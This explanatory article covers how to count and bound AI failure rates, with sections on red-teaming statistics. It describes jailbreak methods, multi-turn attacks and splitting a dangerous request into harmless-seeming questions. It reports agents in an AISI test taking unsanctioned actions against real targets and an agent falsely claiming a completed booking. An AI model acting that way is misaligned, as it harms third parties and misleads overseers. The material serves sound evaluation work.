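# Units of analysis and correlated samples in AI failure-rate statistics

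## Failure rates, sampling and independence

An AI failure rate is the share of a model's outputs or actions that meet a stated definition of unwanted behaviour, such as instructions for making a weapon, an invented citation or a wrongly deleted file. Developers and outside testers estimate it by running the model many times, scoring each result, and dividing failures by the number of results. Kaur (2026) reports in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat safety evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight decisions, so those decisions can depend on estimated failure rates.

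Suppose a tester has a language model answer each of 100 prompts (inputs to the model) 100 times. The answers to a single prompt vary because the model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from the likely continuations. If the tester finds no failures among the 10,000 responses (each a complete output to one prompt), the obvious way to report the result is "0 failures in 10,000".

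The model wrote 10,000 answers, but to only 100 different requests, and it held no conversations with real users. Someone who wants to know how often the model will fail after release needs to know which of these counts measures the evidence, which is unclear from the headline.

### What counts as a failure

A failure is an output or action that meets a stated definition of unwanted behaviour under a stated scoring rule. The rule labels each result "failed" or "not failed", and the grader is the person, code or other model that applies it.

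The scoring rule defines the event being counted and therefore the failure rate, as Kaur points out. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers produces a higher rate from the same model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent that finishes by announcing that it has booked a flight. A grader that reads only this closing message would pass the run, but one that checks the airline's database might find no reservation and fail it. The guide also describes a model that found a loophole in a simulated airline's policy and so served the customer better than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test scored the run as a failure.

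An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running code or filling in web forms. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task, and the trajectory is the record of its steps. A seed is the number that fixes random choices, either in sampling an output or in training a model. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt usually have different sampling seeds but share a training seed.

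Kaur notes that a failure rate depends on the model, the method of provoking failures, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling protocol, and that changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. An agent's failure rate likewise depends on both the model and its scaffold.

### Units and populations

Four more terms distinguish the things that are conflated in the figure "10,000". The last column is written for a tester who wants to make a claim about ordinary use after release.

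| Term | Meaning | In the opening case |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | All the cases that the final claim covers | Every conversation that users will have with the released model |
| Target unit | The item about which the tester makes the final claim | A user's conversation |
| Unit of analysis | The item that the grader scores and the tester counts in the denominator | A response |
| Independent unit | The smallest item whose outcomes the tester can treat as separate draws from the target population | At best, a prompt |

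The qualifier "at best" is needed because the 100 prompts may themselves have a common origin. If one person wrote ten templates and filled each with ten topics, a model that handles one version of a template safely will probably handle the other nine safely too, so the tester has something closer to ten independent draws. The problem is more serious if the claim is about conversations, because single prompts from a test set are then not draws from the target population, however many there are.

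These problems also occur outside AI. *Unit of Analysis Guide, Part 1* (Churchill, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) criticizes many breast surgery studies for counting breasts when they should count patients. Two breasts on one patient share her age, her health and usually her surgeon, so the second adds less information than a new patient would. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* (Parsons, Teare and Sitch, 2018) finds similar problems across biomedical research and warns that analyses that ignore such dependencies are unlikely to be valid and are often highly misleading.

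A study can have more than one correct unit of analysis. *Guidance for biostatisticians on their essential contributions to clinical and translational research* asks reviewers to check the unit separately for each analysis, because it can change with the research aim. Similarly, the 10,000 responses may be excellent evidence about how the model responds to these 100 prompts but rather weak evidence about how it responds to prompts in general.

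### The binomial model

Most calculations with failure counts start from the binomial model. Call each scored item a trial. If there are n trials, each fails with probability p, and no trial's outcome depends on another's, then the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k failures) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. For zero failures the formula shrinks to (1 − p)^n: the first trial passes with probability 1 − p, so does the second, and the probabilities multiply.

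One of the model's two assumptions is that every trial has the same probability of failure, p. Anthropic's guide notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, and prompts surely vary as much. The assumption still holds if the tester draws a fresh prompt at random from the target population for every trial. Before the draw, nobody knows whether the prompt will be hard or easy, so every trial's probability of failure is the average over the population.

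Reusing a prompt causes problems because it violates the other assumption, independence. Trials are independent when the outcome of one does not change the probability of failure in any other. Suppose one prompt in 100 always produces a failure and the other 99 never do, so the overall failure rate is 1%. If one response fails, a second response to the same prompt is certain to fail too, while a response to a newly drawn prompt still has a 1% chance of failing. Changing the sampling seed does not help, because the prompt's probability of failure stays the same.

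Real prompts are seldom so extreme, but responses to the same prompt still tend to fail or succeed together. Statisticians call a group of observations that share something, and so may fail together, a cluster. Here, each prompt's 100 responses form a cluster. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimated rate.

It is easy to assume independence without saying so. Kaur's theorems explicitly include the condition that trials are "approximately independent", but many papers report failure rates without stating such a condition.

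### The bound for zero failures

When a system has no failures in n trials, the natural estimate of its failure rate is 0/n, or zero. The true rate could still be higher, so the tester wants an upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the result.

The Wald interval, which most introductory courses teach, is useless when a sample contains no failures. It extends a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) on either side of the observed failure rate p̂, so when p̂ is zero it runs from 0 to 0. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, advises against the Wald interval for general use even when failures occur.

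The usual replacement is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes straight from the binomial formula. For any observed count, the 95% upper bound is the rate U at which a count that low or lower would have a probability of exactly 5%. When the count is zero, only one term of the binomial formula is left:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, and therefore U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 1,000, the thousandth root of 0.05 is 0.99701, so U is 0.00299, or 0.30%.

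A rule of thumb follows in two steps. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small U, ln(1 − U) is very nearly −U. So nU ≈ 3, and

U ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained it to physicians in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples above about 30. The approximation is slightly conservative because 3/n is always a little above the exact value.

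The numerator of 3 applies to 95% confidence. The general form is −ln(α)/n, where α is the permitted error. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and the numerator rises to about 4.6. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) uses this general form as its starting point.

| Independent trials, no failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 0.1% |
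|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 98% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.100% | 5% |

The row for 520 uses the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that Kaur uses as a worked example. The last column shows why a small sample with no failures proves little about rare failures. A model that fails once in a thousand trials will get through 520 trials without failing more often than not.

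Eypasch and colleagues found the same thing in surgery. They collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Although the observed rate was zero in every series, the upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%, entirely because the series had different numbers of patients.

The formula also gives the number of trials needed to reach a chosen bound. A tester needs 299 independent trials with no failures to bring the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the second figure for an audit of software that flags AI-written text, where a failure is a false alarm on a human's document.

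Some published bounds are two-sided and not directly comparable with the one-sided bounds here. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% error between its two ends, so with zero failures the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n) (Thulin). For 1,000 trials that is 0.37% instead of 0.30%. The lower end is zero whatever the sample size. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a limitation, because in one of its experiments sampling found no harmful response and the interval could not exclude a harm rate of exactly zero. The one-sided bound is the natural choice when the only question is how high the rate might be.

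### What a 95% bound guarantees

The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers each ran an audit of a fixed size and computed the bound this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above the true failure rate. Statisticians call the method exact because this share is never below 95%, though it is often higher. Thulin's paper is largely about how much wider the intervals and larger the samples have to be as a result.

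Any probability for a model's failure rate depends on a prior, meaning a statement of how plausible each rate was before the test. The Clopper–Pearson calculation contains no prior, so the result is not a 95% probability that this particular model fails less than 0.30% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions* rules out the same reading for its own audit. The choice of prior can matter a lot when there are no failures. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, gives a 95% upper limit of 0.30%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who claims to know little in advance, gives about 0.19%.

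*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (*The American Statistician*, 2002) treats this kind of conflict as a reason to include real prior knowledge in the calculation. It also warns that a conservative upper bound may backfire if someone later uses it as an estimate in a prediction or decision. That seems right, and it applies to AI failure rates too. After 1,000 trials without a failure, 0.30% is the highest failure rate that remains plausible, which makes it a poor estimate of the rate to expect.

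The guarantee also depends on the tester fixing the number of trials beforehand. A tester who watches the results and stops when they look good needs a method built for sequential testing.

The bound applies only to the population from which the trials came. A thousand clean responses to hostile English prompts, at one randomness setting and under one scaffold, bound the failure rate for similar prompts under those conditions, but not for long conversations in Portuguese. Kaur lists a match between test inputs and deployment as a requirement separate from sample size, and more trials of the same kind cannot meet it.

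In the opening case, n also depends on which population the claim covers. If the claim covers only those 100 prompts, the tester has 10,000 separate draws and a bound of 0.03%. If it covers the wider population the prompts came from, the defensible bound is between 0.03% and the 3% that 100 trials would give, depending on how similar the answers to each prompt are.

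## Choosing whether to count tokens, responses, conversations or episodes

The same test results can yield several failure rates, because a tester can divide failures by the number of tokens, responses, conversations, agent episodes or users. A token is the piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, that a language model produces at each step. A conversation is a sequence of user messages and model responses in which the model receives the earlier messages as input for each new response.

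Suppose a company reviews a month of logs from a chat assistant. Its grader finds 40 failed responses, which belong to 25 conversations with 10 users, and marks 2,400 tokens in those responses as the offending text.

| Unit | Total in the month | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 6,000,000 | 2,400 | 0.04% |
| Response | 20,000 | 40 | 0.2% |
| Conversation | 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |
| User | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

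All four rates are correct, and the highest is 25 times the lowest. A company that wanted to look good could publish the rate per token, and a critic could reply with the rate per user.

### The five units

**Tokens.** A token counts as failed if it lies inside text the grader has marked, such as an invented citation. The rate per token supports claims about volume, such as how much of the assistant's text an editor would have to strike out. It also depends on the length of the answers. If harmless padding made every answer twice as long, the rate would halve, but users would still receive the same number of bad answers. The rate also doesn't show whether the marked tokens come from one long answer or dozens of short ones. It is the wrong choice when a few words can make a whole answer harmful. A leaked password may take up five tokens of a 500-token answer, which would give that answer a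 failure rate of only 1%.

When the unit is the response, the grader passes or fails each response as a whole. The rate per response supports claims about what the model does with one input of a stated kind, so it suits products that answer once and stop, such as the summary above a page of search results. It is a poor guide to how often people encounter failures, because some users send two messages a month and others send two hundred. It is also the wrong choice when a user can keep trying. Someone who is refused forbidden instructions can ask for a new answer fifty times, and succeeds if any of the fifty complies.

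Testers commonly either count a conversation as failed if any response in it fails, or have a grader judge the whole exchange as one item. The two rules sometimes give different results. For example, a conversation in which the model gives the wrong dose of a medicine and corrects itself two messages later fails under the first rule but may pass under the second.

The rate per conversation supports claims about how often a user's session goes wrong. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated test sessions with its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying to the user and flattery. Flattery is well suited to counting by session because it is often a pattern. Agreeing with a user once is usually harmless, unlike agreeing with each of five contradictory opinions.

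A failure rate per conversation doesn't show how many failures each conversation contained or how early they occurred. It also depends on conversation length, because a conversation with fifty responses has more chances to fail than one with two. That makes it the wrong choice for comparing two assistants whose conversations differ in length. If a redesign leads to longer conversations, the rate can rise even if the responses are no worse.

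Testers can count an episode as a failure either when the agent takes at least one unwanted action or when the episode ends in an unwanted state. They have to say which definition they use, because an agent can break a rule and still reach a good result. The failure rate per episode supports claims about how often the agent fails when someone gives it a task. It does not measure how many violations a failed episode contained, how serious they were or how long the agent ran. Episodes are the wrong unit for an agent that runs continuously. An agent that monitors a company's servers for a year has completed at most one episode, so its failure rate can only be 0% or 100%. A rate per day or per action would be more useful.

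A **user** counts as failed if at least one failure reaches them within a stated period. The period matters because almost every regular user will experience a failure over enough years. The rate per user measures how many people a problem affects, but not how unevenly the failures are spread among them. In the company's logs, nine users might have had one failed conversation each and the tenth might have had sixteen. The rate per user is also the wrong choice when failures harm people other than the user. A fraudster who gets the assistant to write scam emails adds one failed user to the count, even if thousands of people receive the emails.

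### Matching the unit to the decision

The unit should match the decision that the rate will inform. A developer tuning a filter that passes or blocks each response needs the rate per response. A firm deciding whether to let an agent process its invoices needs the rate per episode, because it will be handing over whole tasks. If several people will use the same test results to make different decisions, the tester probably has to report several rates.

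The unit also has to be large enough to contain a complete failure, which can rule out the unit that is easiest to score.

A user might split a dangerous request into six questions, each of which a chemistry student might plausibly ask. If the model answers all six, it has given instructions that it would have refused to give in one piece. A grader that sees one response at a time would find no failures in six responses, while a grader that reads the whole exchange would find one failure in one conversation. The conversation count is the relevant one for deciding whether to release the model, since the instructions have reached the user either way. A determined user could also put each question in a separate conversation, in which case the tester would have to look at everything that user asked.

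Larger units give fewer trials and therefore looser bounds. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 conversations of six responses each and sees no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate per conversation, or 0.05% per response if the 6,000 responses are treated as independent trials. The per-response bound is six times lower, but it is the wrong bound for a tester who wants to know how often conversations fail, and responses within a conversation are unlikely to be independent.

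Some failures cannot be assigned to particular tokens, so the smallest workable unit for counting them is the response. Suppose a patient asks whether she can take two medicines together, and the model describes each accurately but omits that the combination is dangerous. Every sentence is true, so a grader who has to mark the offending tokens must mark either nothing or the whole answer. Contradictions cause a similar problem. If an agent states at the start of a report that a backup succeeded and at the end that it failed, the fault lies in the pair of statements, and either one might be correct.

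The opposite difficulty arises when one item contains many failures. Suppose an agent completes 100 episodes and in one of them deletes 40 files that it should have kept. The failure rate is 1% per episode, and the average is 0.4 deletions per episode. A manager deciding whether to delegate the next task should look at the 1%. Someone budgeting for file recovery needs the average, and would also want to know that all 40 deletions happened in one episode. The deletions do not show that the problem is common. A single mistyped command may have caused all of them, in which case a different grader could reasonably have counted one violation. Episode counts depend less on this kind of judgement.

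Episodes of very different lengths raise another problem because we can average over them in two ways. Suppose an agent runs ten episodes, nine with 10 steps and one with 910, and takes exactly one bad step in each.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled: all bad steps divided by all steps (10 of 1,000) | 1.0% |
| Averaged: the mean of the ten per-episode rates (nine of 10% and one of 0.11%) | 9.0% |
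| Episodes with at least one bad step (10 of 10) | 100% |

Pooling gives every step the same weight, so the long episode supplies 91% of the data. A step in a short episode counts 91 times as much as a step in the long one if the episode rates are averaged instead, because each episode then has equal weight. The pooled rate suits someone who has to review every step and wants to know how many will be bad. The averaged rate describes the share of bad steps in a typical task. Neither rate is much use to someone who needs tasks with no bad steps, and this agent has not completed any such task.

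The pooled rate also depends on the mix of episode lengths in the test. If long episodes are rarer after release than in the test, the rate per step will change even if the agent behaves the same on tasks of each length.

### Actions, runs and models in the AISI incident

A case from the summer of 2026 shows how much these choices can change a headline figure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unsanctioned actions that some of the agents took on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

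AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 episodes, which it calls runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI also reports the number of runs for each of these two models, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per run |
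|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 | 0.06 |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 | 0.16 |

Dividing the 19 unsanctioned actions by the 122 runs gives an average of 0.16 per run. Written as 15.6%, this average could be mistaken for the share of runs that went wrong, but it is almost twice that share. Calculating a rate per action would require the total number of actions the agents took, including permitted ones, which AISI's summary does not give.

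The count of 19 cases also depends on what counts as one action. AISI states that the cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. A diagram from AISI's technical paper, reproduced on a software developer's weblog (Willison, 2026), shows one agent's timeline lasting 34.5 hours. An analyst could divide a connected series of messages and file transfers over that period into a few actions or many. The count of 10 affected runs depends much less on such decisions.

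The 8.2% figure for all runs has a different weakness, because it depends on how AISI divided the runs among the models. Mythos 5 accounted for 35% of the runs and 89% of the unsanctioned actions. If AISI had given each model the same number of runs and each had kept its observed rate, the overall figure would have been 3.4%, the mean of the seven per-model rates. Neither average is much help with a decision about a single model, for which the tester needs that model's own rate from the table.

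Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports the 17 actions by Mythos 5 but not the model's 43 runs. Readers therefore could not tell how much of the high count reflected the model's behaviour and how much reflected the amount of testing. The run counts make it fairly clear that it was mostly behaviour, since GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly as many runs and only one went wrong.

When the model is the unit, two of seven models, or 29%, took at least one unsanctioned action. This is the weakest of the rates because the five models with no such actions had only 44 runs in total, an average of about nine each. A model that misbehaved as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did, in one run out of 35, would complete nine independent runs without an incident about 77% of the time. Some of the five may therefore have the same tendency but too few runs to reveal it.

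An evaluator planning another test of this kind with Mythos 5 should probably start from the per-run rate of 20.9%, because the decision is whether to start a run under similar conditions. But in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, and some agents found and reused material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not all independent. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The rate for ordinary customers, who use these models with the filters on, could be very different.

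### Several attempts at one prompt

Testers often sample several responses to each prompt, so even in a simple test without conversations or agents, the denominator of a failure rate could be the number of prompts or the number of responses. If a report doesn't state which one it uses, readers may be unable to tell.

Anthropic's 2023 announcement *Claude 2* is an early example of a comparison without a stated unit. Anthropic scored its models automatically on a large set of harmful prompts, with regular manual checks, and reported that Claude 2 was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3. This might mean that half as many responses were harmful, or that half as many prompts produced any harmful response. These claims differ if a developer samples more than one response per prompt.

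A worked case shows how much information is lost. Suppose a test has 328 prompts, the developer samples five responses to each, and the published result is that the scorer flagged four prompts. The rate per prompt is 4 in 328, or 1.2%. The number of harmful responses among the 1,640 depends on the rule for flagging a prompt:

- If one harmful response is enough, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, so the rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%.
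- If it takes three of the five, the flagged prompts produced between 12 and 20, but each of the other 324 prompts may have produced up to two more. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.7% to 41%.

A reader who knows only the number of flagged prompts cannot narrow these ranges. The developer could narrow them by publishing how many of the five responses to each prompt failed.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) develop this point into a general argument about red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Red teams usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this figure, despite its name, generally reflects the share of goals the attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that succeeded. A goal might be getting instructions for a phishing website, and an attacker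 may make hundreds of attempts at it. The researcher therefore needs an aggregation rule to turn the outcomes of those attempts into one result, and different rules measure different quantities.

In an invented example, a researcher tries three jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's refusals) on each of four harmful requests, making 12 attempts. The first jailbreak works on requests 1 and 2, the second only on request 3, and the third only on request 4. The success rate is 33% if the researcher counts successful attempts (4 of 12), 50% if they count requests on which the best single jailbreak works (2 of 4), and 100% if they count requests on which at least one jailbreak works (4 of 4). According to Chouldechova and colleagues, published papers have used the label "Top-1" for both the second and third calculations.

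Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta. One attack, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model samples its text. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the prompt. Generation Exploitation's inventors reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. They ran 500 steps of the Greedy Coordinate Gradient search on each prompt and then scored a single response. For their own attack, they sampled 392 responses to each prompt, eight at each of 49 settings, and judged only the one that a scoring model picked as most promising.

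In effect, the 89% estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often one particular response does. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time, 392 independent samples have a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of including at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison between the two figures to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They suggest that a fairer test would also have allowed the rival method 392 attempts, taken from the strings that its search had already produced.

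They also reran part of the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 prompts at each of the 49 settings. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily as the settings became more random. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many prompts, but on others they raised the chance of success from almost none to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

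Two extreme cases can have the same average rate per response but very different shares of prompts that produce at least one harmful response in 49 attempts. If 20 prompts in 100 always produce a harmful response and the other 80 never do, both the rate per response and the share of prompts are 20%. If every prompt instead has a 20% chance of producing a harmful response on each attempt, the rate per response is still 20%, but nearly every prompt will produce at least one within 49 attempts.

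Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from a large study of 17 jailbreak methods and put them to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on the same model, also with roughly 50 attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different automatic judges, so the five-point gap means little. The original study had compared its jailbreaks with a baseline of a single attempt per request, which succeeded 31% of the time, so much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

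"At least one success" is still a useful measure when an attacker can retry freely, because a rate based on single responses would understate the danger. The number of attempts should reflect how many the attacker could make. That might be ten if the service locks an account after ten refusals, and many more if the attacker can run a copy of the model at home. A figure of 392 that comes from multiplying 49 settings by eight samples has no such justification.

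Two failure rates may not be comparable even if they use the same aggregation rule. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true failure rate of 50%, and a judge correctly classifies about 80% of each model's responses. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, it reports a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

Kaur also uses a larger unit, counting a whole red-team campaign as one trial however many messages the attackers send. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would find harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, so a campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless responses to provide as much evidence, if the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%. Kaur chose these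 rates to show the structure of the argument and did not measure them, and whether any real campaign discriminates so well is an open question. The calculation is still a good reason not to rank tests by the number of items they count, because one campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts, or none if it would succeed equally often against safe and unsafe models.

### Single-turn and multi-turn tests

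A single-turn test scores one response to one prompt. In a multi-turn test, the attacker replies to the model, perhaps by rephrasing a refused request or working toward it in small steps. Single-turn results alone may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-prompt and multi-turn tests on 15 commercial models, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products and has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, so the findings need independent confirmation.

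| Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

The first two models have almost the same single-turn rate, but GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate is more than double that of Claude Opus 4.5. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest single-turn rate in the group, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite has the lowest multi-turn rate, at 7.89%. A buyer who chose a model for a chat service on single-turn results alone could easily choose the wrong one.

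It is less clear that the additional turns caused the differences. All three Amazon models did better on the multi-turn test than on the single-turn one, Nova Lite by 34.74 points. Apart from chance, that could not happen if each conversation had opened with the same prompts as the single-turn test and one harmful response had been enough to count it as failed, because later turns can only add failures. The two tests must therefore differ in their attacks, scoring or unit as well as in the number of turns. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal.

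Settings also affect the rate. When Conley and Chang switched on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, in which the model works through a problem before answering, its multi-turn rate fell by 44.83 points. They tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that many finished products add, so a company's own chat service could have a quite different rate from the underlying model.

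The multi-turn rate is measured per attack, and the 6,986 attacks took place in only 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 in each. If GPT-5.4's conversations all had about that many attacks, its rate of 24.68% would be compatible with anywhere from about 25% to 100% of conversations containing a successful attack. The share would be about 25% if the attacks within each conversation all succeeded or all failed together. It would be 100% if the successes were spread as evenly as possible, because there would be more than one for every conversation. A company deciding whether to release a chat assistant needs to know what share of conversations fail, and it cannot work that out from the rate per attack.

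## Converting a failure rate from one unit to another

Testers usually score responses, but many decisions depend on how many conversations or users a failure will reach. The standard conversion starts from the failure rate per response, p, and the number of responses in a conversation, k:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each response fails independently with probability p, a conversation of k responses contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a model fails on 0.1% of responses and a conversation has 20 of them, this probability is 1 − 0.999^20, or 1.98%. This is slightly less than 20 × 0.1% = 2% because a few conversations contain more than one failure but count only once.

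Like the binomial model, the conversion assumes that responses fail independently and at a constant rate. It also assumes that a single failed response fails the whole conversation, so the formula doesn't apply if the grader excuses mistakes that the model later corrects.

The formula also requires every conversation to have the same number of responses, k. If lengths vary, using the average for k gives too high an answer. For example, if p is 5% and half of all conversations have 2 responses while the other half have 38, then 48% of conversations fail, but the formula gives 64% for the average length of 20. When p is as low as 0.1%, the difference is negligible.

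### Failures that occur together

Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong, and the answer can change a great deal without it. In 1,000 conversations of 20 responses, a failure rate of 0.1% produces 20 failed responses on average, however they are distributed. They might occur in 20 different conversations, or all in one conversation where every response fails. A formula that covers both cases is

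P(at least one failure) = kp / m,

where m is the average number of failed responses in the conversations that have any. Since m cannot be less than 1 or more than k, the share of failed conversations must lie between p and the smaller of kp and 1.

| How failures occur (p = 0.1%, k = 20) | Failed responses per failed conversation | Share of conversations with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in one conversation | 1 | 2% |
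| Independently | 1.01 | 1.98% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.1% |
| Always all 20 together | 20 | 0.1% |

In the beta-binomial model, each conversation has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two responses in the same conversation. The first row would require one failure to make another less likely, perhaps because the AI model becomes more careful after a mistake. If conversations differ only in how prone they are to failure, the share cannot exceed the 1.98% for independent responses.

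Correlation can therefore lower the rate per conversation, but it also makes both rates harder to measure. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 conversations of 20 responses each. If the responses are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 22% of the rate, whether the tester estimates the rate per response or per conversation. With ρ = 0.1, it rises to 38% of the rate per response and 30% of the rate per conversation. A tester who knows only the rate per response, and has no estimate of ρ or m, can conclude only that the rate per conversation is between 0.1% and 2%.

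The company logs in the previous section are a small example of this effect. The failure rate was 0.2% per response and the average conversation had four responses, so if failures were independent, 0.8% of conversations would contain one. The actual share was 0.5%, because the 40 failed responses came from only 25 conversations, so m = 1.6.

The formula kp/m also works when conversations differ in length, as long as k is the average length, but p is no longer a lower limit on the share of conversations that fail. If 99 conversations have one good response each and one conversation has 100 bad ones, about half of all responses fail but only 1% of conversations do.

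### ChatGPT users and their messages

OpenAI has published figures that can be used to estimate m for real users. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe users' messages, not model failures, but the conversion from messages to users works the same way.

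The calculation also requires the number of messages per user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 each. If the flagged messages came from users at random, 0.26% of users (1 − 0.9999^26) would send at least one in a week. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is about a quarter of that. The average user sends 0.0026 flagged messages a week, and dividing this by 0.07% gives an m of 3.7, the average number of flagged messages a flagged user sends in a week.

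This estimate is rough, mainly because OpenAI rounded its figures. The 0.01% could be from 0.005% to 0.015%, and after also allowing for rounding in the 0.07%, m could be between 1.7 and 5.9. Usage may also have changed between July and October, and the two sources may not count exactly the same users. But even 1.7 is well above the 1.0 that random scattering would produce, so the flagged messages are probably concentrated among fewer people.

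OpenAI warns that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives. If these fall roughly at random, they add users with one flagged message each, and people who really are in difficulty send more flagged messages each than the estimate suggests. The estimate also doesn't show what share of a flagged user's weekly messages is flagged. Three or four messages could be most of what an occasional user writes but a tiny share of what a heavy user writes.

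OpenAI also reports that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT. If such messages occurred independently, 0.77% of users would have at least one. The average number of these messages per affected user, m, is about 5.

The suicide figures in the same post, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, don't give a valid m because they measure different things. The user figure covers conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation. Some of the messages therefore come from people who are not in the 0.15%. Calculating m from these figures gives 8.6, which is probably too high because it attributes those people's messages to the users in the 0.15%. A valid calculation would need OpenAI to apply one definition to both units.

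### Rates per step, token or hour

Agents can run for hours, and a tester may want to convert a failure rate per step, token or hour into a rate per episode. The conversion uses the hazard, which is the chance of a first failure in the next unit, given none so far. If the hazard h is the same at every step, the chance of at least one failure in t steps is 1 − (1 − h)^t. In continuous time with a constant hazard λ, it is 1 − e^(−λt). An agent with a constant hazard of 1% per hour has a 21% chance of failing within a day and an 81% chance of failing within a week.

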